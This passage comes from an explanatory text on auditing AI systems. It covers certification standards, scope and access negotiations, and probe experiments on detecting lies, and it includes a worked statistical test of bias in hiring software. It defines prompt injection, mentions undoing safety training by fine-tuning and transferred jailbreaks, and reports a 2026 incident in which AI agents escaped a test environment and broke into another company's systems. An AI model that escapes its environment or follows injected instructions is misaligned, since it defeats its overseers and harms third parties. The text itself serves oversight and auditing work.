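After the second stage, the audit team recommends whether to certify the company, and the certifier makes a separate decision. The company must deal with any nonconformities before it can be certified. The certificate lasts three years, though the certifier can suspend or withdraw it during that time. In the second and third years the auditor returns for a *surveillance audit*, which takes about a third of the original time and usually covers only a sample of the controls. To renew the certificate, the company needs another full audit.

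### How a certified company can sell a biased product

The hiring company could obtain its certificate and keep selling its biased ranking software. Its risk register lists bias, and its staff compare the selection rates every quarter, as the policy requires, and report the ratio of 0.70 to a committee. The committee reasons that employers ultimately decide whom to interview, accepts the risk and sets a date to review it. The auditor finds a known risk, a responsible manager, a regular measurement and a recorded decision. A strict auditor might challenge the committee's reasoning, but a more lenient one could accept it because the company has managed the risk as it said it would.

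The bias could also go unnoticed. The company might test for differences between men and women but never between racial groups. Or the certificate might cover the company's interview-scheduling tool but not its ranking software, so the auditor would have no reason to examine the rankings.

Defenders of management standards reply that a one-off test has worse blind spots. An outside auditor might test the ranking software in March, find a ratio of 0.95 and pass it. If the company switched to a new language model in June and the ratio fell to 0.70, the March result would no longer apply. A company with working controls would test the new version before release and have someone with the authority to stop it. A complaints procedure could also reveal problems that no tester had thought to look for.

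Manheim and colleagues make a broader case for auditing the process as well as the product. An auditor who examines only the finished model can miss tampering with the training data, because it may leave no visible trace there. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power likewise oversee the whole design process, since nobody can judge safety from the end result alone. Manheim and colleagues also want process audits to go beyond checking policies and records. They point to American aviation assessments in which employees say how important safety is to their work, and to crewed spaceflight, where managers gave junior decision-makers more power to stop a project.

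Controls can catch faults that appear after a test, but only if the company measures the right thing and acts on the result, and a certificate is weak evidence that it does either. Tamura, Sigman and NSAI all list greater trust as a benefit of certification, and Sigman and NSAI add a competitive advantage, but none offers data on whether certified companies sell fairer products. A buyer who cares about bias should therefore ask for both the certificate and recent test results on the product itself.

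### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers' emails and issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to certify them. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires tests of the product. Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of audit software, describes testing with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email telling it to reveal other customers' data.

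Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that takes about four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps close them and then tests the agent. An independent auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the certifier BSI offers to audit only the company's policies, processes and operational controls, while AIUC conducts the technical tests. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

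AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, which partly addresses the complaint that fixed standards go out of date. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program released in early 2023 that combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that models that only produced text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. With quarterly revision, however, two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

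The controls fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. According to Schellman's description, the society area covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and threats to national security. None of the six is devoted to equal treatment of different groups. The tests for harmful outputs might catch an agent that insults women, but not necessarily one that recommends fewer women for interviews.

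In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its products to put forward, and that the company also chooses its auditor. Companies can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone, even though these controls call for judgement. Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

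AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, so they have a reason to be strict. This sets AIUC apart from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. But that incentive protects people only against harms that lead to insurance claims. An agent that leaks a customer's data could cost AIUC money, but an applicant whom an agent unfairly ranks 80th will probably never find out, and so will never make a claim.

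AIUC-1 is now sold together with the more established SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the SOC 2 criteria as the framework that licensed independent accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant issues an opinion, which is technically an *attestation* and not a certificate. Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no requirements specific to AI, although a company can ask the accountant to examine some AI controls. The AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

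The AICPA and AIUC announced their joint offering in October 2026. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the "business risk" of AI systems and agents. That term fits, because the audit mainly serves companies buying agents and should help them judge whether an agent will leak secrets or make costly mistakes. Unfair treatment of outsiders matters in such a review mainly if it could cost the company money.

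Desai, whose firm Schellman audits against AIUC-1, calls the joint offering a promising step. In the same article, Desai argues that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review. Schellman says it does not advise the companies it audits, but AIUC helps companies close gaps before testing them. AIUC's tests would be more convincing if someone else ran them or repeated a sample, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

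### Which companies hold certificates

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic have all announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to the website AI CERTs, and corporate customers increasingly ask for them. These companies sell many AI products, and a certificate covers only the activities that its holder submitted for audit, so a customer may be using a product that no auditor considered. The scope line on the certificate is therefore a better guide to what was audited than the company's name.

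AIUC-1 certificates are narrower still. The accounting firm KPMG has one for an agentic system of its own, but it does not assess the quality of the audits KPMG sells. KPMG also names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as certified. Fieldguide holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Together these cover one product's resistance to attack, the company's management of AI and its general controls over information, but a customer would still have no measurement of bias.

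KPMG is joining a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies that helps shape AIUC-1. This makes AIUC-1 partly an industry standard, with the weakness that Manheim and colleagues describe. Many of these companies presumably buy agents, which gives them a reason to want strict tests. But they would want to protect themselves first, and the people they use the agents on have no similar role in shaping the standard.

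Zeltser suggests some checks for buyers, which would also be useful for other certificates:

- Find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered.
- Ask how the auditor tested the controls that depend on judgement.
- Ask for the latest quarterly test as well as the annual certificate.
- Check whether the company also holds ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management around the agent.

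### The European standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring software. European standards, called *harmonised* standards, are meant to supply the detail. Once the European Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting harmonised standards for high-risk AI, but the work has run well behind its original timetable.

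ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a 2026 edition with the "EN" label that European standards carry. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself create the legal presumption, so a seller of hiring software could hold a certificate against the European edition and still have to show separately that its product meets the Act's requirements.

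An existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may save a product certifier some work, however, because ISO/IEC 42006 allows the certifier to take it into account instead of repeating the same checks. The certifier would still have to examine the ranking software itself, and could do so against a criterion such as a minimum impact ratio.

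## Fixing the scope and getting access

A criterion such as a minimum impact ratio leaves open which rankings to count. The company and the auditor settle this when they agree the *scope*, the list of what the auditor will examine. For the hiring software, they have to choose:

- the product and version, since the company may sell several tools and each employer may run them with its own settings;
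- the uses, such as ranking warehouse workers, nurses or graduates;
- the groups to compare, including combinations such as older women;
- the harms, such as unequal selection, leaks of applicants' data or rejections that nobody can explain;
- the period that the applications come from, and how long the result stays valid;
- who may change this list once the work has begun.

An auditor hired to compare how software treats men and women might notice that it marks down anyone with a gap in their employment, which could hurt people who have been ill. If only the company can widen the scope, the auditor may be unable to investigate this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge, with quick independent mediation if the company objects.

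### A true result that misleads

Suppose the ratio of 0.70 from the earlier example came from warehouse jobs, where the software recommended 50% of the men and 35% of the women. For office jobs, it recommended 50% of the men and 48% of the women, a ratio of 0.96. If the scope covers only office jobs, the auditor can truthfully report that the software treats men and women almost equally in the roles tested. A warehouse manager who reads "independently audited, ratio 0.96" would wrongly conclude that the result applies to warehouse jobs too.

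Adding the warehouse jobs to the scope might not fix this. If office applicants outnumber warehouse applicants by four to one, the combined ratio is about 0.91, which still passes the four-fifths rule. The auditor would have to report the two kinds of job separately.

Brundage and colleagues call this sort of mistake, drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part, an *abstraction error*. They describe four ways it can happen at a frontier developer. The auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the configuration in use is no longer the one tested. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. The company may also protect its public product well but store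 the model itself insecurely.

They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. That makes sense for a developer with dozens of models, some of them secret. It would often be excessive for a seller of hiring software, where a clear statement of which jobs and groups the auditor tested would prevent most of the confusion.

Scope also depends on bargaining power. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR carried out the only external investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information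 from their report.

Lawmakers can also set too narrow a scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology says New York City's law on hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### What each kind of access can answer

Once the scope is fixed, the auditor needs enough access to cover it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of access beyond black-box access. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect and modify the model itself, *grey-box* access exposes some of its internals, and *outside-the-box* access covers information about how the company built and uses the system. The table applies these terms to the hiring software and counts interviews with staff as outside-the-box access.

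| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Rankings for any application it submits | Does the software recommend women less often than men? | Which part of the software causes the difference? |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the raw score behind each decision | How close did rejected women come to the cut-off? | Would further training bring back a bias that the company says it removed? |
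| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain a copy | Does the model work out an applicant's sex from other details? | Did managers know about the bias before release? |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, internal test results, staff | Did anyone test for bias, and what happened next? | How does the current version rank applicants unlike any the company tested? |

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

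As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly worked with black-box access. The researchers thought this was too little. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so it can show that a fault exists but not that there are none. It also cannot tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it.

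With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to look for dangerous knowledge that safety training may have hidden. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

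The auditor can also look inside the model for signs of a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor could only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with white-box access could also check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence than the conversations alone that the chatbot won't tailor its answers to users' politics. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

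Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed ones. This only partly supports the case for white-box access, because the researchers needed it for the open model but not for the models they were attacking.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it shows how the particular system behaves, works with any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is too little for some questions. However, a black-box test is only reliable if the company gives the auditor the same system it gives customers and returns that system's real answers.

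### What the 2026 experiments found

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps, and whether other resources could replace it. They simulated an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, to perform an audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, using its size to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

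The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the number of queries per estimate from 4 to as many as 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the hiring example, the gap between men and women is 0.15, so an error of 0.10 could hide most of it. An auditor who was refused access to the model's internals would therefore lose little if they could submit more applications instead.

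In the second task, a dishonest company answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. The probe had to detect these responses among honest ones from 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's decisions scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind each decision raised the result by 0.08 on average, adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The average with all three was still only about 0.7, although it includes the weakest probes and the smallest sets of queries.

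The third task was to detect lies told by four language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit came from access to the internal layer nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer, they scored 0.98.

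The probes did worse on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues had trained them on models instructed to deceive, and with the most data and full access the probes averaged 0.99 on lies of that type. They averaged 0.67 on lies that arose in other ways, and for one type more access made the results worse. An auditor who bought a lie detector because of the 0.99 average could miss many lies.

The experiments support choosing access to suit the question, and an auditor can use them to negotiate when a company refuses to open its model. They don't resolve the disagreement with Casper and colleagues, because two of the three tasks used tiny models with five input features, and nobody tested the value of retraining a model, reading its training data or interviewing staff. The charts comparing the resources also show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt might do worse.

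### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers state how much confidence their work supports, using a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels*. At higher levels, auditors need more time and access and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What a good result supports | What auditors may still miss |
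|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, and a little internal information | The system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records, interviews across departments | The company does what it says in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, long-running concealment |
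| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, all training data, any decision or relevant employee | The conclusion is very likely true | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

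Even at the first level, auditors would have more access than an ordinary customer. They could switch off the filters that block certain requests and see the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which Casper and colleagues would class as grey-box access. METR's investigation at OpenAI would fall short of this level because it lasted six days and the researchers could not query the main model.

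In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They described the first level as the peak of existing practice. They thought the third and fourth, which were not yet feasible, might become so during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The scale would make audit-washing harder, because a company would have to misstate the test's level to present a three-week test as a full inspection. But the scale covers only safety and security, so even a level 2 audit may not test for bias. The cost would also be too high for many small sellers of hiring software, though a bias audit of one product should be far cheaper.

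### Why companies limit access

Companies give three main reasons for refusing access. Auditors might reveal trade secrets, or see personal data in the training material or in users' conversations. A leak could also help someone steal the model and run it without the company's safeguards. Laws such as privacy rules and export controls sometimes restrict what a company may share.

These worries have some basis. Brundage and colleagues cite two frontier developers that have had research secrets stolen. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities. But Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They add that developers have strong incentives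 to limit access where the law doesn't require it. When a company limits access, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is protecting a secret or avoiding a bad result.

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators placed inside their companies. Outside experts replied with a list of conditions in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks about placing the evaluators. Another source said the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an outsider needs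 to judge a model's risk.

### Ways to share secrets safely

Other industries let outsiders examine sensitive material, and writers on AI audits borrow most of their answers from them.

*Secure facilities* let auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, so the model never leaves. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Companies considering a merger similarly place confidential files in a "clean room" open only to a few people.

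A secure room can also help the company watch the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from observing the tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would have the AI companies' employees watch the embedded evaluators work. This might prevent leaks, but it would also show the company what the evaluators are looking for and might make staff less willing to talk to them.

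Confidentiality terms make an auditor liable for leaks, and professional bodies can add penalties. Financial auditors already work under such terms. Another measure reported by Reuters would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Like a cooling-off period, this would shrink the pool of available evaluators.

*Redacted public reports* omit secrets, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. The public has to trust that the company has removed only what it needed to. An independent referee could check the redactions, much as Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access.

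*Privacy-preserving methods* let auditors obtain results without seeing the sensitive material. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use these to write their tests, and then send the tests to the company to run on the real model and data. A more technical option uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

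None of these methods helps if the company refuses access. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors can. This could work if the company has already agreed to an audit and needs the report, but it puts less pressure on a company that never agreed to one.

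### Testing without permission

Uninvited auditors don't need the company's agreement, but its terms of service can still stop them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of popular systems commonly banned users from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to do. A company could close a tester's account for this, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

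Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect them. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

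Testers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits for unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers fear these consequences enough to study milder problems or share their findings only with friends. Much of the testing Longpre's team knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download and run them without an account that they might lose. The team's evidence comes from informal conversations with people who chose to do such research, so it leaves out anyone the risks deterred entirely.

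"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two voluntary promises. Under the first, a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows published rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and respect other people's data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their own policies at the time.

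A *technical safe harbour* would protect testers' accounts. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

An obvious objection to safe harbours is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection would depend on how people behaved, so anyone who misused the system would lose it. This answer is less convincing for protecting accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what they will do. Approving researchers in advance would help, but a company could choose friendly partners and leave out its critics. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, provided that the protection depends on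 good practice and victims of real harm still have a remedy.

Companies can act on such proposals quickly when they want to. After seeing an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety, although the researchers found the new wording ambiguous. But a company's promise cannot protect testers from criminal charges, such as those for generating illegal images, so governments would have to provide that protection.

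A safe harbour also helps only those who can get an account. The hiring company sells its software to employers, so an outsider would have to apply for real jobs with invented applicants. Even then, the outsider would see only who got an interview, not whether the software or a recruiter had rejected the others.

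## Testing the system

An auditor who has the software's decisions can start by comparing selection rates, as in the earlier example. But a single ratio can hide a large gap between smaller groups, so a proper bias test takes several steps.

### A bias test from start to finish

Suppose the hiring company retrains its software after the impact ratio of 0.70 was found, and the auditor tests the new version on 1,800 recent applications. The software advances 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 256 of 800 women (32%). The impact ratio is 0.32 divided by 0.40, or 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If the software had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.797 and the company would have missed the threshold.

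The auditor next asks whether chance could explain the gap. A *two-proportion test* compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce:

1. Overall, the software advanced 656 of 1,800 applicants, or 36.4%.
2. If both groups really had that rate, the gap between them would typically vary by √(0.364 × 0.636 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)), or about 0.023. This is the *standard error*.
3. The actual gap of 0.08 is about 3.5 times as large, so the test gives a *z* of 3.5.

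Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the software advanced men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this wide would turn up about once in 2,000 such samples. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a *z* of 2, which the office that polices hiring by US federal contractors has endorsed, according to DCI Consulting.

The auditor then splits the same applications by race as well as sex.

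| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Rate | Ratio to white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 252 | 42.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 400 | 148 | 37.0% | 0.88 |
| White women | 500 | 170 | 34.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 300 | 86 | 28.7% | 0.68 |

The software advanced 38.4% of white applicants and 33.4% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.87. It passed the four-fifths rule for sex and race separately, but it advanced Black women at about two thirds of the rate for white men.

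This result doesn't require any special bias against Black women. Multiplying the ratio for Black men (0.88) by the ratio for white women (0.81) gives 0.71, close to the actual ratio for Black women of 0.68. Two modest gaps can each pass the test and still combine into a failure, which is a good reason to check combinations of race and sex, as New York City's bias-audit law requires.

### What the auditor can conclude

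The auditor can report that the software met the four-fifths rule for sex on these applications, but this does not show that the software is unbiased. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which contains the rule, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Here the gap is far larger than chance would explain, and 64 more women would have advanced at the men's rate.

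The sample is also too small to show whether the software's underlying ratio is above or below the 0.80 threshold. A 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.71 to 0.91. For Black women compared with white men, it runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. So the auditor can be confident that Black women did worse than white men, but slightly less confident that their underlying ratio is below 0.80.

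A large *z* doesn't establish the cause either. The men in the sample might have had more relevant experience. The auditor could resubmit the same applications, changing only the applicant's sex and any clues to it, such as first names. If the rankings stayed the same, the software would not be reacting to sex directly. It could still be ranking applicants higher for something that fewer women have, such as an unbroken employment record.

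None of these figures proves unlawful discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

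These steps suggest that, after finding the ratio of 0.68, the auditor could usefully check which part of the software produces the gap, whether that part predicts anything about job performance, and whether another version could predict it equally well with a smaller gap.

### When applicants do not state their race or sex

The auditor can only calculate these ratios if applicants have stated their sex and race. Without data on race, the software in the example would have passed with a ratio of 0.80.

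Partly missing data can be just as misleading, because the ratio can change even when the software's decisions don't. Suppose everyone in the example states their sex except 100 of the rejected women. The records would then show 256 of 700 women advancing, and the ratio would rise to 0.91. If 40 of the successful women had left the question blank instead, the ratio would fall to 0.71.

If answers about race or sex are missing at random, the main effect is a smaller sample. But people may be less willing to answer after a rejection, or if they expect discrimination. The auditor should report how many answers are missing from each stage and calculate the ratio under the best and worst plausible assumptions. Employers can help by asking everyone before the software makes its decision and not using the answers in the ranking. Some auditors guess race or sex from names and addresses, which introduces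 errors that may differ between groups.

American employers may soon keep less of this data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to propose dropping record-keeping requirements related to the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*.

### The rule's uncertain legal position

Four federal agencies adopted those guidelines in 1978. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law behind them might apply to AI hiring tools. But in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional, though it noted that they were still in effect.

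The law firm Crowell & Moring advises that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for unequal effects. The EEOC has since submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The OPM, which sets personnel rules for the federal government, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations.

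An ethics auditor can keep using 0.80 as a threshold even if the guidelines are changed or withdrawn, because an audit's criteria can go beyond the law. The report should then explain who chose the threshold and why, and should not present a pass as legal protection.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

The impact ratio is based on the idea that groups should advance at similar rates. Other definitions of fairness depend on whether the software judged people correctly. *Equal opportunity* means that suitable applicants from every group have the same chance of advancing. *Predictive parity* means that the people who advance are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group.

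Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a warehouse job. 500 of the men and 300 of the women would do it well, perhaps because fewer women have had the chance to learn the work. The software advances 500 men, 400 of them suitable, and 300 women, 240 of them suitable. It finds 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of the people it advances in each group are suitable. It satisfies both definitions, but its impact ratio is only 0.60.

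The company could raise the ratio to 0.80 by advancing 400 women, but only 300 women are suitable. At most 75% of the women advanced would then do the job well, compared with 80% of the men, which breaks predictive parity. Alternatively, the company could advance only 375 men, 300 of them suitable. It would then advance 60% of the suitable men and 80% of the suitable women, which breaks equal opportunity.

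The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. For any group:

selection rate = share of applicants who are suitable × share of suitable applicants who advance ÷ share of advancing applicants who are suitable

If the last two quantities are the same for men and women, the impact ratio equals the ratio between the shares who are suitable, here 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.60. Even software that made no mistakes would have this impact ratio.

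A similar conflict lay behind the argument over ProPublica's analysis of reoffending scores. ProPublica had compared how often Black and white defendants were wrongly flagged, while Northpointe defended its product by arguing that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

The example also assumes that someone knows which applicants are suitable. But an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and managers' ratings of the people it hired may be biased. A company that defends a low impact ratio by citing predictive parity should therefore have to show that its measure of good performance is fair.

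### Who should choose the definition

The choice of definition affects who suffers from the software's mistakes. A suitable applicant whom the software rejects loses the chance of a job, while an employer wastes an interview if the software advances an unsuitable one. The software company has more reason to worry about wasted interviews, because employers are its customers. Neither the company nor an auditor it pays should choose the definition alone.

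American law has not settled on a minimum standard, though lawmakers and courts are the obvious people to set one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disadvantaged Black applicants. The Court held that the employer's lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the requirements.

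The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal effects pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could use the results and risk a claim of unequal effects, or discard them because of the candidates' race. The Supreme Court later ruled that discarding them was unlawful discrimination. The Office would treat unequal outcomes as a way to detect intentional discrimination, so an unequal effect alone would not be enough for liability.

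Whatever the legal minimum is, the company could propose a definition for its product and explain what kinds of mistake that definition would allow. Groups representing job applicants should be able to comment before the test, when nobody knows which definition will make the software look best. The auditor should then commit in writing to a main measure and report the others alongside it.

### The audit of pymetrics

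*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a bias audit of pymetrics' software in unusual detail. The company called this work a "third-party audit", which prompted the open letter mentioned earlier.

Job applicants played twelve short games on a computer or phone. Some of the employer's best staff in the same role, typically 50 to 100 people, had already played them, and pymetrics trained a model to identify applicants who played similarly. It then tested the model for bias on a separate group of players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, usually more than 10,000 people. It promised an impact ratio of at least 0.80 at two cut-offs, which let through roughly the top half and the top 30% of players. The promise would not cover an employer that interviewed only the top 10%.

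In the summer of 2020 the auditors read the company's code and analysed the data from one completed client project. They also read the code from six others. They asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Does the model use sex or race as an input? | No, and it uses no obvious substitutes such as postcodes |
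| Can a client get a biased model past the check by supplying bad data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | The software would not prevent it, but staff complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague reviews the work |
| Does the way the company prepares its data distort the result? | Missing data differed between groups, but this had little effect on the ratio |

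The third question covered elaborate forms of cheating. For example, a client might have one employee play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 people. Manipulated data sometimes led to a model that failed the bias check, but the auditors could not produce a biased model that passed it.

For the fifth question, the auditors looked at what happened when a player skipped part of a game. The company filled each gap with the median result for all players, which might misrepresent groups that played differently. The auditors filled the gaps in other ways and recalculated the ratio. The model still passed, even with a cut-off that let through only the top 20%.

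The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. On those terms, the invented software with ratios of 0.80 and 0.87 would also have passed, and the audit would have missed its ratio of 0.68 for Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard beyond the regulations could have exposed it to a legal dispute.

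The auditors also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. This matters because selecting applicants by lottery would give an impact ratio close to 1 without measuring anything about them. The audit did not cover versions customised for particular clients or the company's later checks on real applicants.

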